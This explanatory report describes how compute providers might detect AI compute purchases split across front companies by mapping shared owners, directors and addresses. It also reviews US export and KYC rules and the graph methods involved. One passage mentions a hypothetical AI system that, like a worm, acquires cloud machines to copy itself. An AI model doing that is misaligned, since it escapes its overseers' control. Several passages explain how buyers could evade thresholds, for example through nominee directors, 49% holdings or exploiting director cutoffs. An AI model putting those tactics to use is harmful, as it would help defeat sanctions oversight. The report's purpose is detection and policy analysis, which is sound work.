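# Detecting split-up AI compute purchases through shared owners and representatives

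## Why a buyer would split compute purchases, and which rules look to its owner

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The usual measures are arithmetic operations, or the number of chips in use multiplied by the hours they run. Few developers own all the chips they need, so most rent the rest from compute providers, which range from the largest cloud firms to small specialists and resellers. A buyer splits a purchase when it divides one large order among several accounts or providers so that no part looks large. The literature calls this compute structuring, a term borrowed from banking, and Seferis and Fist have proposed a method for detecting it.

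Training a frontier AI model, one about as capable as the best in existence, takes so much compute that governments have begun to write rules based on the amount. Such rules need a threshold, and a buyer who wants to avoid notice can try to stay below it by appearing as many customers. Anti-money-laundering investigators have dealt for decades with companies that look separate but have the same people behind them. They search for shared owners, directors and other representatives, and record what they find in an ownership graph, a network whose points are companies and people and whose lines are ownership or representation. The same technique might let a compute provider see one buyer behind many accounts. Its usefulness would depend partly on how many accounts the buyer needs and partly on whether anyone has a duty to find out who owns a customer.

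### The size of the purchase

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve, and every adjustment requires arithmetic. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute used for training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, much faster than hardware prices had fallen. Egan and Heim argue that most developers cannot practically build and maintain their own data centers at that scale, which is why they rent so much of their compute from providers.

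A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report a model to the government once its training reached 10^26 operations. A buyer might want to finish a run of that size in 100 days on Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022. Nvidia gives the H100 a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second for ordinary ("dense") calculations on 16-bit numbers, and quotes twice that for data with many zeros. Chips in a training run average less than their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for each other, so this example assumes 40% of the dense figure.

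The number of chips is the total number of operations divided by what one chip delivers over the whole run:

chips = 10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 8,640,000 seconds) ≈ 29,000

That makes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of two dollars an hour, the bill would be around $140 million.

Now suppose a provider looks closely at any customer with more than 1,000 chips. This threshold is invented for illustration and doesn't come from any law or provider's policy. A buyer who needs 29,000 chips could stay within it by using about 30 accounts, each paying just under $5 million over the 100 days. Each account would be a big customer, but nothing about it alone would suggest a frontier developer.

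The figure of 30 accounts depends on the buyer's schedule and on where the threshold is set. A buyer with 200 days needs half the chips and about 15 accounts. A provider that set its threshold at 100 chips would force the original buyer to open nearly 300 accounts, but it would also have to examine many more ordinary customers. A regulator interested only in frontier models might set the threshold at 10^26 operations per customer, in which case two accounts would be enough.

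### What a provider knows

A provider can measure how much compute a customer uses without reading the customer's data or code. Egan and Heim point out that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations, so they already have the figures needed to apply a compute threshold.

The provider knows much less about who is buying. Egan and Heim reported in 2023 that US cloud providers were not required to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute. A provider may run credit checks for its own protection, but it has little commercial reason to go further if the customer pays on time.

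An invented case shows what going further would involve. One of the 30 accounts is in the name of Larkfield Analytics, an Irish company. Larkfield is the nominal customer, the person or company named on the account, and may be acting for someone else. A Cypriot holding company owns Larkfield, and an AI developer in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The developer is the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. Its founder holds most of its shares, so he is Larkfield's beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company, directly or through other companies. Know-your-customer (KYC) is the duty or practice of establishing who a customer is and who is behind it. A shallow KYC check would stop at Larkfield's certificate of incorporation, while a thorough one would trace the ownership chain to the founder.

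Larkfield also has a director in Dublin, Maeve Keane, who signs its contracts. She is a representative, a person entitled to act for a company. Legal representatives and proxy holders are also representatives. If Keane only lends her name and takes instructions from Shenzhen, she is a nominee, someone who appears as director or owner on behalf of another.

Suppose Keane is also a director of Brightwater Genomics, another of the provider's customers. The two companies have never paid each other, so nobody studying their transactions would connect them. Their common director is a tacit link. To find it, the provider has to establish that the "M. Keane" in one file and the "Maeve Keane" in the other are the same person, which is called entity resolution. If enough of these links connect several customers, the provider can treat them as a cluster and review them as one possible buyer. The provider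 may still be wrong, because Keane might work for a firm that sets up companies for foreign clients and sit on two hundred boards for reasons unrelated to AI. Flagging Larkfield and Brightwater would then produce a false positive, a flag on customers that had not split up a purchase.

Honest customers also split their purchases. A company may rent from three providers because none has enough chips available, or let each research team open its own account. So finding several accounts with one owner proves very little, and the interesting cases are those where the customer has tried to make the accounts look unrelated.

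### The trick with cash deposits

For decades, US banks have had to report cash transactions above $10,000. A depositor with $90,000 who wants to avoid a report can make ten deposits of $9,000. This is called structuring, and US law makes it a crime when the purpose is to avoid the report, even if the money was legally obtained. Depositors who expect the teller to recognize them recruit other people to bring in the cash.

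The law also requires a bank to add together the cash deposits of a single business day when it knows they were made by or on behalf of one person, and to report the total if it passes the limit. The report therefore depends on what the bank knows about the people behind the deposits, so someone who splits the cash among ten couriers with no visible connection will avoid it.

A buyer can split compute across accounts much as a depositor can split cash, but split compute is harder to recombine. Ten $9,000 deposits add up to $90,000 with no further effort, because a dollar is worth the same in any account. For chips in 30 accounts to serve as a 29,000-chip training run, they must work on the same model and pass partial results to each other throughout the run. That communication may leave traces in network traffic and timing. A provider could use the ownership graph to look for the same buyer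 without those traces, and before the run begins.

### From a proposal to a duty

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for compute, modeled on the one used in banking. The US government would set a threshold in total operations and revise it as training methods became more efficient. Providers would gather information on customers above the threshold, look for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile supplied by the government. The Department of Commerce would build new capacity to run the scheme. Microsoft had already suggested something similar.

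Egan and Heim base much of their case on a comparison with selling chips. An exporter cannot recall a chip once it has shipped, and a buyer can combine small shipments, each harmless on its own, into a large cluster. A provider of rented compute, they argue, can see how much each customer uses and can cut the customer off at any moment. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to cloud computing, which a bill before Congress in July 2023 would have imposed. They expected American firms to lose market share under a ban while China built its own capacity or went elsewhere, and they considered controls above a threshold more precise.

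The argument is good, but it assumes that "each customer" is the right unit. A buyer with 30 accounts can accumulate small rentals just as a smuggler accumulates small shipments, and the provider can then know each account's usage exactly without knowing the buyer's total. Egan and Heim wrote that keeping evasion of the threshold in check would need collaboration among providers, and between providers and government, and they wanted requirements that could withstand attempts to avoid detection. The precision they claim for cloud controls holds only to the extent that such measures work.

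They also raise the possibility, in a footnote, that the party seeking compute is an AI system that, like a computer worm, acquires machines to copy itself onto. They argue that providers should therefore make sure that whoever opens an account is a legitimate legal entity. An ownership check helps in this case only if it reaches a real person, because a chain of properly incorporated companies with no person behind it would pass a check of the paperwork alone.

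In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule that would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, including their beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty drew on the 2023 executive order and lost that support when Trump revoked the order. The identity check is based on a separate order from January 2021. It is the more useful half of the rule for detecting split-up purchases, because it would put the names of beneficial owners into providers' files. But unless a provider compared those names across customers, it could verify 30 customers correctly without noticing that they all had the same beneficial owner.

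### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, American export controls covered exporting chips but not renting access to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls for the Commerce Department, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under the export regulations. As the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data center abroad could therefore serve customers in a country where shipping the same chips would have required a license.

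An interim final rule, in force since November 19, 2026, narrows that opening. Its purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for artificial intelligence.) The operative section, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips when the party doing so knows that they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country in Country Group D:5, the U.S. list of arms-embargoed countries. China, including Hong Kong, is on the list.

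The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Otherwise the Bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule amounts to a licensing system with a threshold. It is closer to what Egan and Heim wanted than to the ban they argued against.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip capability in US export rules. A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Nvidia's later B200 has a dense 16-bit peak of about 2,250 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 36,000, so roughly 330 of them reach it.

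| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP per chip | about 15,800 | about 36,000 |
| Chips at the 12,000,000 TPP threshold | about 760 | about 330 |
| Chips for 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of peak | about 29,000 | about 13,000 |
| Parts needed to stay under an invented line of 1,000 chips | 30 | 13 |
| Parts needed to stay under 12,000,000 TPP | 39 | 39 |

The last two rows show an advantage of writing the threshold in TPP. A threshold set as a number of chips becomes easier to evade with each new generation, because each chip does more. With a TPP threshold, the buyer in the example needs to split the purchase into 39 parts with either of these two chips. Each of the 30 accounts in the original example, with its 1,000 H100s, would exceed the American threshold by itself.

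TPP measures capacity, though, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold would have counted total operations. A capacity test therefore doesn't distinguish a customer that holds 750 H100s for a week from one that holds them for three years. In theory, a buyer could stay just below the capacity limit in a single account and complete the run without splitting, but it would take more than ten years. That delay makes the limit effective against a single account, and a buyer who wants to finish sooner has to split the purchase.

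### Whose compute counts toward the total

A buyer deciding how to divide the order would want to know whether the 12,000,000 applies to each covered customer separately or to the combined amount a data center supplies to all its covered customers.

The published descriptions are consistent with both readings. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in its summary and background to the rule, refers in one place to significant compute "to or for an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and in others to significant volumes supplied to "companies". Wiley Rein's account uses the singular. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, uses the plural and suggests that operators with several sites consider separating compute for covered customers from compute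 for everyone else. That advice makes most sense if the covered customers count as a group. But the firm also lists the threshold and the mechanics of aggregation among the key issues industry should consider commenting on, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

If compute is totaled separately for each customer, an openly Chinese developer could in principle rent through 39 subsidiaries in one data center and keep each of them under the threshold. Whether this works depends largely on whether subsidiaries with the same ultimate parent count as one entity. If they do, the provider has to know which customers share a parent before it can calculate the total, and an ownership graph is the natural tool for that.

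If the data center must add up all its covered customers, a buyer gains nothing there by dividing an order among openly Chinese-owned accounts. The first 760 H100s use up the allowance whether they go to one company or to fifty. Unrelated Chinese customers would also push one another over the threshold. The buyer's remaining option inside that data center is to hide the parent so that its accounts don't appear to belong to covered companies. This reading therefore gives buyers more reason to hide ownership.

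The rule applies its threshold to a single data center or a set of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose networks let them pool resources, share work and copy data so that they run as one, and a digital connection can count as a link. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over three connected buildings. But 39 data centers belonging to unconnected companies could each supply 750 H100s and stay below the threshold, even if the customer openly disclosed its Chinese parent. Arguably, a training run across all 39 would itself link them, but the customer would have created those links, and each operator might not know about the other 38 data centers.

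### What the parent test requires of a provider

Awareness matters because the license requirement depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability that something is so, as well as certainty. Officials can infer knowledge from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. An operator therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions of a customer that has no website or staff and pays by wire transfer from Shenzhen. It would be in a much better position if it had asked sensible questions and received convincing forged answers.

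The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in Macau or a listed country owns or controls them, directly or through other companies. The duty continues after the chips are delivered. If a data center later begins to supply significant compute to covered companies, its owner or operator, or whichever party makes the transfer, needs a license at that point. Data centers already doing so when the rule appeared have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from its effective date, to obtain a license if they want to continue.

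This gives an operator abroad a legal reason to trace Larkfield Analytics' ownership past the Irish and Cypriot companies. If the operator traces it to Shenzhen, it counts Larkfield as a covered customer. If the chain seems to end with a Cypriot investor and nothing else looks odd, it counts Larkfield as an ordinary customer, and Larkfield can rent as many chips as it can pay for.

That last possibility shows that the ultimate-parent test checks where a customer's parent has its headquarters, not whether a purchase has been split up. A provider can apply it to 30 customers one at a time, find that each has a parent in an unlisted country, and comply without noticing that they all have the same parent. A developer in London or California that wanted to train a frontier model unobserved would pass without hiding its ownership. The rule has a different purpose, so this is hardly a defect, but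 it limits how much the rule can help a regulator worried about secret training runs in general.

The requirement is also limited by geography. It applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and the Bureau's summary is about overseas data centers, although its background text refers to data centers "wherever located". An American data center that buys its chips and rents them out domestically therefore seems to fall outside the requirement. The 2024 customer-identification proposal was aimed at American providers, so the two measures complement each other on paper.

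The November rule does lead data center operators to collect evidence. An operator that has traced every large customer to its parent and kept the records has most of what it would need to compare customers. Making the comparison might also change its legal position. If it finds that Larkfield shares a director and an address with three companies it already knows to be Chinese-owned, it would have trouble arguing later that it suspected nothing. This gives a careful operator a reason to compare its customers, but it also gives a cynical one a reason to avoid doing so, which the language on wilful avoidance is meant to discourage.

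### Two further rules on chips

A January 2026 rule addresses remote access through conditions on chips that go to China itself. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved license applications for certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the Bureau gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Applicants have to meet several conditions, including one on know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The US government therefore relies on a company in China that rents out the chips to check customers who may be anywhere. Someone who fears that check can present a nominal customer to the company, as Larkfield's owner does in Ireland.

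The other rule is the most explicit about how to calculate ownership. The Bureau keeps an Entity List of companies and organizations that need a license to receive American goods and technology. For years, if a listed company set up a subsidiary under a new name, the restrictions did not automatically apply to it. In September 2025 the Bureau issued the Affiliates Rule, also called the 50% rule, which extends the restrictions to any company that is at least half owned by listed parties. Indirect holdings count, and holdings are added together, so a company is covered if two listed companies each own 30% of it. To apply the rule, an exporter has to follow shareholdings upward through each layer and add them up, which is a calculation on an ownership graph and can't be done from a list of names alone.

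The Affiliates Rule was in force for only a few weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025. Shortly before that year ended, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued the suspension through January 10, 2027.

If the stay ends then, the rule will mainly affect chip sales, since the Entity List governs exports and the Bureau has not generally treated rented computing as an export. It would still matter to anyone building ownership graphs for compute, because chip sellers and their distributors would have a legal reason to buy ownership data and trace holdings of 50% or more, and many of their customers are compute providers. A listed developer could stay below that threshold by holding 49% of each of its 30 front companies and leaving the rest with friendly nominees.

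## How shared owners and representatives are turned into a graph

A provider that has traced the ownership of its large customers has a file on each one. To find a split-up purchase, it must compare the files, and 5,000 customers make about 12.5 million pairs. A graph makes this manageable because the provider can ignore any pair with no person, company or address in common.

The approach comes from work on financial crime. Fronzetti Colladon and Remondi (2017), in *Using social network analysis to prevent money laundering*, studied the clients of a factoring company, a business that buys other firms' unpaid invoices. They proposed drawing the tacit links between clients with the same owner or representative, so that an analyst could spot possible groups of criminals. Much of the field uses fairly simple tools: Deprez, Vanderschueren and colleagues (2025), in *Network Analytics for Anti-Money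 Laundering*, reviewed 97 papers and found that about half of the original studies relied on network features defined by hand. A provider therefore wouldn't need new mathematics, but its choices in building the graph would determine whether a cluster contains three customers or three thousand.

### Collecting the records

The provider starts with its own account files, which hold each customer's legal name, registration number, billing address, signatory and chip usage. Company registers add directors and, in some countries, shareholders. Commercial databases such as Orbis combine company registers from many countries.

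*Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry* (Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen, 2021), a Dutch study, used Orbis records of 1,894,265 companies and their 1,365,181 directors. The records included each company's current and past addresses, current and past directors, some financial data and the location of its ultimate owner. The study counted proxy holders and other authorized representatives as directors. A compute provider would also want to do this, since anyone who can sign for a company can rent chips for it. Past directors are useful too, because a buyer might replace Maeve Keane at Larkfield Analytics a week before appointing her at Brightwater Genomics, and a graph of current positions would then show no link.

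Company databases cover some countries much better than others. *The Effects of Data Quality on the Analysis of Corporate Board Interlock Networks* (Garcia-Bernardo and Takes, 2016) compared an Orbis snapshot of 160 million companies with official European counts. Orbis was nearly complete for Norway, Sweden, Finland and Estonia, but had large gaps for Poland, the Netherlands and Germany, mostly among small companies. A company newly set up to rent chips will usually be small, so it is among the companies that such databases cover worst.

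### Deciding who is who

The provider now has to work out which records refer to the same company or person. Companies are easier to match if both records carry a national registration number. Records of people rarely include a number that the provider can look up elsewhere, so it has to match them by name, and the result depends heavily on how strictly it compares the names.

In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman had to match names to count the authors in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. Matching on surname and first initial gave 1,090,584 authors, while matching on surname and all initials gave 1,520,251, or 39% more. The looser rule merges different people, and the stricter one splits a person who sometimes leaves out a middle initial. Newman treated the two figures as lower and upper bounds on the number of authors. Bounds aren't enough for a compute provider, because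 it has to decide whether a particular M. Keane is the same person as Maeve Keane.

Misspellings need a measure of similarity. One common method cuts each name into overlapping three-letter pieces, or trigrams. "Keane" gives KEA, EAN and ANE, while "Kean" gives only KEA and EAN. Cosine similarity divides the number of shared pieces by the square root of the product of the two totals:

similarity = 2 ÷ √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82

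Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen compared company names with a method that gives rare pieces of a name more weight. Vistra Management Services and Vita Management Services scored 80% similarity but were different companies, whereas Sempter Fidelis B.V. and Sempter Fidelis Beheer B.V. scored 92% and belonged to the same group. After reviewing the results, the team chose a cutoff of 90%. That suited Dutch company names, but a provider with customers in Shenzhen and Dubai would have to choose its own, probably a different one for each script and naming custom.

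Dates of birth help more than better spelling rules. Suppose a register contains 50 different directors with the same common name, born at random over 40 years. They form 1,225 pairs. If the register gives only the month and year of birth, as the British one does, about 2.6 of those pairs will match by coincidence on average. With full dates, the average drops below 0.1.

If the provider fails to match two records of the same person, it misses links between that person's companies, although other evidence may still connect them. If it merges two people, it creates false links. For example, if two women named Maeve Keane each direct two of four companies, there are two true links, but merging the women produces six links, four of them false. The merged Keane also appears to direct four companies rather than two, so a provider that discounts busy directors will give less weight to the two true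 links as well.

### Who counts as an owner

A person either is or isn't a director, but ownership can be partial and held through layers of other entities. The provider therefore needs a rule for indirect stakes before it can add an owner to the graph.

The simplest calculation multiplies them. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a customer has 36% of the customer, and would receive 36% of any dividends the two companies passed on in full. For a whole network, let A be the matrix of direct holdings, in which the entry A_ij is the fraction of company j that i owns. Then A² contains the holdings that pass through one intermediate company, A³ those that pass through two, and so on. Adding them all gives

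total holdings = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)^−1

where I is the identity matrix. The sum has to settle on a finite value. *Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) gives a sufficient condition, that the largest eigenvalue of A is below one, and notes that ownership networks always meet it. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, describe a more general version, A(I − αA)^−1, in which an α below one reduces the influence of long chains. At α = 0 only direct holdings remain, and α = 1 gives the formula above.

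Companies that own shares in themselves or in each other complicate the sum. If a founder owns 60% of a company and the company holds 10% of its own shares, the series gives 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or about 67%. This is correct because the founder owns 60 of every 90 shares that the company doesn't hold itself. But when the owner is itself part of a ring of companies, the series can count the same stake again on each pass around the ring. *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs* (Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers mostly at the Bank of Italy, avoids this by excluding any path that passes through the starting owner again.

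Multiplication measures a person's financial interest, which can be a poor guide to who makes the decisions. The founder with 36% of the customer has a majority at both levels, so she can appoint the holding company's board and, through it, the customer's. *Recursive Rules with Aggregation* (2020) gives the usual definition of control, under which one company controls another if the shares it owns directly, plus those owned by companies it already controls, exceed 50%. A program starts with the companies controlled through direct majorities, adds the shares those companies own, and repeats until it finds no new controlled company.

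Suppose Ines Ortega owns 60% of each of two holding companies, one of which owns 30% of a customer and the other 25%. Neither holding company controls the customer, but Ortega controls both holding companies, so she controls 55% of the customer's votes. Her ownership stake, found by multiplying the holdings, is only 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 33%.

| Structure | Stake by multiplication | Result under majority control |
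|---|---|---|
| 60% of a company that owns 60% | 36% | Control |
| 60% each of two companies that own 30% and 25% | 33% | Control, with 55% of votes |
| 51% at each of three levels | 13% | Control |
| 40% each of four companies that own 25% each | 40% | No control |

The bottom row shows a case that the majority rule misses. Someone who owns 40% of each of the four owners may well be the most powerful person in the structure, particularly if the other shareholders are scattered or friendly. Abeltino and colleagues make the related criticism that fixed thresholds can overlook minority shareholders with real influence. A lower threshold, such as the 20% that some studies of ultimate control use, would include this person, but it would also give some companies several "controllers" and so create more links.

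Legal systems differ in how they calculate indirect ownership. In the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, *Article 52 Beneficial ownership through ownership interest* (Better Regulation, 2024) sets a threshold of 25% and requires banks and others to multiply the stakes along each chain and add the results. *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) covers indirect control, which must exist at every level of the structure. Ortega is a beneficial owner under either article. The regulation applies from July 10, 2027, and William Fry, an Irish law firm, attributes the change partly to member states' inconsistent methods of calculating indirect ownership. German practice, for example, requires more than 50% at each level and allows holdings to be added but not multiplied, according to Deloitte Legal, so the person in the bottom row would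 not qualify.

American sanctions law also follows the chain of ownership. If a blocked person owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) treats B as blocked, although multiplying the stakes gives only 25%. A provider that buys ownership data from several countries should therefore store the individual stakes and calculate ownership itself. Otherwise two files could list different owners for identical structures.

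Control is the better starting point for finding split-up purchases, because the provider wants to know who could order several companies to use their chips on one model. A passive investor with 30% of each company usually couldn't. *The network of global corporate control* (2011), a study of transnational corporations, likewise gives the majority shareholder full control in its main calculation, and also tests versions in which minority shareholders keep some control.

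### From people to links between companies

After matching people and defining owners, the provider can draw a graph with companies on one side and people on the other. A line connects each person to every company they own, direct or represent. In an invented example, six customers each rent fewer than 1,000 H100s, the illustrative limit used earlier, so none would attract attention alone.

| Customer | H100s | Shared connections |
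|---|---|---|
| Alder | 900 | Ortega, majority owner |
| Birch | 800 | Ortega, majority owner through two holding companies; Lind, director |
| Cedar | 950 | Lind, director; Novak, representative |
| Dogwood | 700 | Novak, representative; formation agent's address |
| Elm | 600 | Formation agent's address |
| Fir | 950 | None |

Birch has the ownership structure from the previous example, so the provider links Birch to Alder only if the provider has calculated control or set a low ownership threshold. Dogwood and Elm share a formation agent, a firm that registers companies for clients, often at its own address. About 4,000 other companies are registered at the same address.

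The provider writes the two-sided graph as a matrix B, with a row for each company and a column for each person. An entry is 1 if the two have a tie and 0 otherwise. Projection turns this into a graph of companies alone, by multiplying B by its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged:

(BBᵀ)_ij = Σ_p B_ip × B_jp

For each person p, the product is 1 only if p has a tie to both companies. The sum is therefore the number of people that companies i and j share. Using only the columns for Ortega, Lind and Novak, the four connected customers give this result:

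| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cedar | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Dogwood | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each 1 off the diagonal marks a tacit link between two companies. The diagonal entries are the number of the three people each company has as owners or representatives. Alder and Dogwood have no one in common and are connected only by a chain through Birch and Cedar.

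Projection discards information, so the provider should keep the two-sided graph too. Three companies that all link to one another might have one common director, or three directors who each sit on a different pair of boards. The projected graph looks the same in both cases. A dense cluster of customers may therefore reflect only one director who sits on many boards. *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs* points out that many two-sided graphs lead to the same projection, and that even random ones produce tightly connected groups when projected.

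### Discounting busy directors

Keane's two hundred boards would produce 19,900 links between companies. In the Dutch data, only 36,543 directors, under 3%, held three or more positions, but people with many positions account for a disproportionate number of links.

Some researchers remove directors who have very many companies. *The relevance of higher-order ties* (2024) leaves out those with more than 50 from its network of corporate boards. This rule is easy to implement, but a buyer who knows the cutoff can easily exploit it by using a director with 51 companies, who would not appear in the network.

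Newman's solution was to weaken the links instead. In the original setting, two scientists who write a paper with many others probably know each other less well than two who write one alone, so each paper with n authors adds 1/(n − 1) to the tie between any two of them. Applied to companies, a person with ties to k companies adds 1/(k − 1) to the link between each pair:

w_ij = Σ_p (B_ip × B_jp) ÷ (k_p − 1)

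If two companies share three people, who have ties to four, two and three companies respectively, the link between the two would have a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 11/6. Keane, with her two hundred boards, would contribute 1/199, or about 0.005.

The provider must count k from the company register. If it counts only its own customers, and two of them are among Keane's companies, her k will be 2 and her weight will be 1, the maximum. The weight also falls steeply at first, from 1 for two companies to a half for three. *The Impact of Projection and Backboning on Network Topologies* (2019) finds that this kind of weighting greatly exaggerates differences between hubs of different sizes, and compares it with gentler alternatives.

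The discount makes sense for a director with limited time, but not for a controlling owner. If Ortega controls 30 customers, she can give orders to all of them, yet the formula would reduce the weight of each link to 1/29 and weaken the pattern the provider is looking for. A better rule would give every link through a shared majority owner a weight of 1 and let a reviewer deal with governments and investment funds that control hundreds of companies.

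A buyer who appoints one director to all 30 front companies benefits from the same discount. The provider can correct for this by estimating how many of a person's companies would be among its customers by chance, and comparing that with the actual number. Suppose 1 in 400 registered companies rents chips from the provider. If customers were randomly distributed, a professional director with 200 boards would have an average of 0.5 companies among them, and about 1 in 11 such directors would have two or more. A director with 30 boards would have an average of fewer than 0.1, so if all 30 are customers, coincidence is implausible. A buyer can still hide its companies by hiring a busy nominee who works for many unrelated clients.

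In the six-customer example, Lind has 5 companies and Novak has 41. With 4,001 firms at the agent's address, the links are now:

| Link | Reason | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Alder–Birch | Same majority owner | 1 |
| Birch–Cedar | Director with 5 companies | 0.25 |
| Cedar–Dogwood | Representative with 41 companies | 0.025 |
| Dogwood–Elm | Address with 4,001 companies | 0.00025 |

### Loose and strict clusters

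The simplest way to form clusters is to take connected components. The provider picks a customer, adds everyone linked to it, and repeats this for each new addition until no one is left to add. The only other decision is how strong a link must be to count.

| Rule | Largest cluster | Combined H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Any link | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood, Elm | 3,950 |
| Weight of at least 0.02 | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood | 3,350 |
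| Weight of at least 0.2 | Alder, Birch, Cedar | 2,650 |
| Same majority owner | Alder, Birch | 1,700 |

Every rule in the table produces a cluster above 1,000 chips, so the provider would review Alder and Birch under any of them. The choice of rule affects how much of the purchase the provider sees and how many uninvolved customers it reviews. If Ortega is behind the first four customers, the strict rule captures about half of her compute. If she is behind only Alder and Birch, the loosest rule puts Cedar, Dogwood and Elm under suspicion because of two people and an address with thousands of users. No rule adds Fir to the cluster, so the provider would miss its 950 chips if they are also hers.

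*Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement* (Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla, 2023) built two-sided graphs linking Mexican shell companies to their shareholders, administrators and representatives, projected them onto the companies, and used the connected components as groups. This worked well, but its two cases had only 90 and 138 companies, and the tax authorities had already listed all of them as shells. A provider would be working with a much larger network of mostly honest customers.

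Much of a large network tends to join into a single connected component. Bellomarini and colleagues studied an Italian ownership graph with 6.98 million companies and people. The average component had about five members, but the largest had more than 1.5 million. In the Swedish network of shared directors that Garcia-Bernardo and Takes examined, 94,496 of 260,611 companies were in one component. A suspect group of that size is too large to be useful to a reviewer.

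Raising the ownership threshold helps a great deal. When the Italian study linked companies only through stakes above 50%, it found 283,281 groups with an average of 2.8 companies each, but the largest still had 21,436. The calculation took about two hours on an eight-core machine, so computing power isn't the obstacle. A provider would see only the companies that rent its chips, but it would still want a size limit above which it splits a group or examines it by other means.

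Some cleaning methods from other research would remove links that a compute provider needs as evidence. Garcia-Bernardo and Takes merged companies that had the same board and ultimate owner, then merged others with similar boards and positions in the network. This cut the average number of links in Sweden's main component from 22.2 to 5.5. They wanted to study relations between independent firms, so links inside a corporate group were irrelevant to them. A compute provider can still draw a group as a single point, but it has to keep the list of members and add up their chips.

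### How one wrong link merges two groups

Suppose ten customers share one owner and another ten share a different owner. Each company is linked to every other company in its group. If the provider wrongly decides that a director in one group is the same person as a director in the other, this creates a single link between the groups, and grouping by connected components puts all 20 customers in one cluster. If each customer rents 600 chips, the provider then has one suspected buyer with 12,000 chips instead of two groups with 6,000 each.

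Community detection is designed to resist this. It looks for groups whose members have more links to one another than to outsiders. A common way to score a proposed division is its modularity:

Q = Σ_c [L_c ÷ m − (D_c ÷ 2m)²]

Here m is the number of links in the whole graph, L_c is the number inside group c, and D_c is the sum of its members' link counts. The squared term is roughly the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance. In the example, each group has 45 internal links, and the false link between them brings m to 91. Keeping the groups apart gives Q = 2 × [45/91 − (91/182)²] ≈ 0.49. Putting all 20 members in one group gives Q = 0, so the algorithm separates the groups despite the false link.

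Community detection may split up a careful buyer's network, because that network can look like a series of weak bridges. Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood form a chain with one link between neighbors. If the provider ignores the weights and the agent's address, leaving the chain whole scores 0 and cutting it in the middle scores 0.17. Community detection would therefore separate Birch from Cedar, whether or not Lind is working for Ortega.

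Results can also vary from run to run. Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla used the popular Louvain algorithm to group the government agencies that had hired the shell companies. Because the grouping can depend on the order in which the algorithm processes the agencies, they ran it 1,000 times in shuffled order and kept the most frequent result. That is fine for research, but a provider would have more trouble explaining to a suspended customer that they belonged to the cluster in most of the runs.

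In *Detection of money laundering groups using supervised learning in networks* (2016), Savage, Wang and colleagues considered both approaches when designing a system for AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. Their network had 20.9 million parties, 11.7 million of them in one component. They rejected community detection because most algorithms assume a single type of link and tend to produce enormous groups in the middle of a network, while investigations usually concern a small number of people.

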